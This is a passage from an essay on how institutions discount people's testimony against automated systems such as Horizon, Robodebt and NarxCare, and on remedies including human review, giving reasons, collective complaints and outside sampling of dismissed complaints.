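A second objection is that an institution has to discount some of what people tell it. Some patients lie to get opioids, and the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry accepts that postmasters or their staff sometimes caused real shortfalls by mistake. This objection is also correct, and an accurate discount is no injustice in Fricker's sense. However, a discount that is accurate for a group can be badly wrong for one of its members. If 30 per cent of flagged patients misuse their drugs, a doctor has reason to question all of them, but a doctor who disbelieves all of them will be wrong about the other 70 per cent. A discount is also only a reason to rely less on someone's word, not a reason to refuse to look at a record that would settle the matter. The institution still owes the person an answer, just as an office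 owes one to residents whose bias it has proved.

### What is known about remedies

Human review of automated decisions, the most common proposal, has a discouraging record. Auditors, investigators, lawyers, judges and juries reviewed Horizon cases, and most trusted the data. Dutch judges upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 2019. In a 2022 article, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight.

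Carney's rulings on Robodebt suggest when review can work. He was independent of the department, could demand proof of a debt and had the power to set it aside. His rulings did not stop the scheme, because each applied to only one person. A review system therefore also needs a rule requiring the institution to look for other people affected when a reviewer finds a fault that could extend beyond one case.

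Giving reasons should help, because the person affected often knows the missing fact. Kathryn would have recognised her dogs' prescriptions, and many Robodebt claimants could have spotted the averaging if someone had shown them the calculation. There is less evidence on how often reasons change the outcome. Reasons are useless if the person cannot understand them or nobody reads the reply. Reasons for one decision also don't show whether a system is accurate in general. For NarxCare, Wang and colleagues want the kind of evidence that Apple gave American regulators about its watch's heart monitor, including the data behind the monitor and how well it performed in different groups of people.

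People have exposed these failures most successfully by complaining together. The postmasters lost many individual cases before they won as a group. A Dutch lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed that many of her clients had used the same childminding agency and had the same trouble, which suggested that the tax authority was at fault rather than the parents. In Australia, volunteers collected hundreds of accounts of Robodebt on a website called Not My Debt, and a legal aid organisation brought the test case in which the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

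It is also slow and expensive. The postmasters won in court ten years after they organised. Legal and funding costs took about £46 million of their £57.75 million settlement, and they had to campaign again for proper compensation. The Inquiry has recommended a permanent public body to run redress schemes, which might spare future victims a second campaign for compensation but would not help them win in court.

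Institutions could make it easier to discover a shared problem. If the postmasters' helpdesk had published how many callers reported an unexplained shortfall each month, postmasters would have known at once that they were not alone. An office that discounts complaints could also send a random sample of them to an outside investigator. If it had dismissed 2,000 complaints and the investigator found that 20 out of 200 were justified, it would know that it had probably wronged about 200 people, give or take 80, and needed to reopen the other 1,800 cases.
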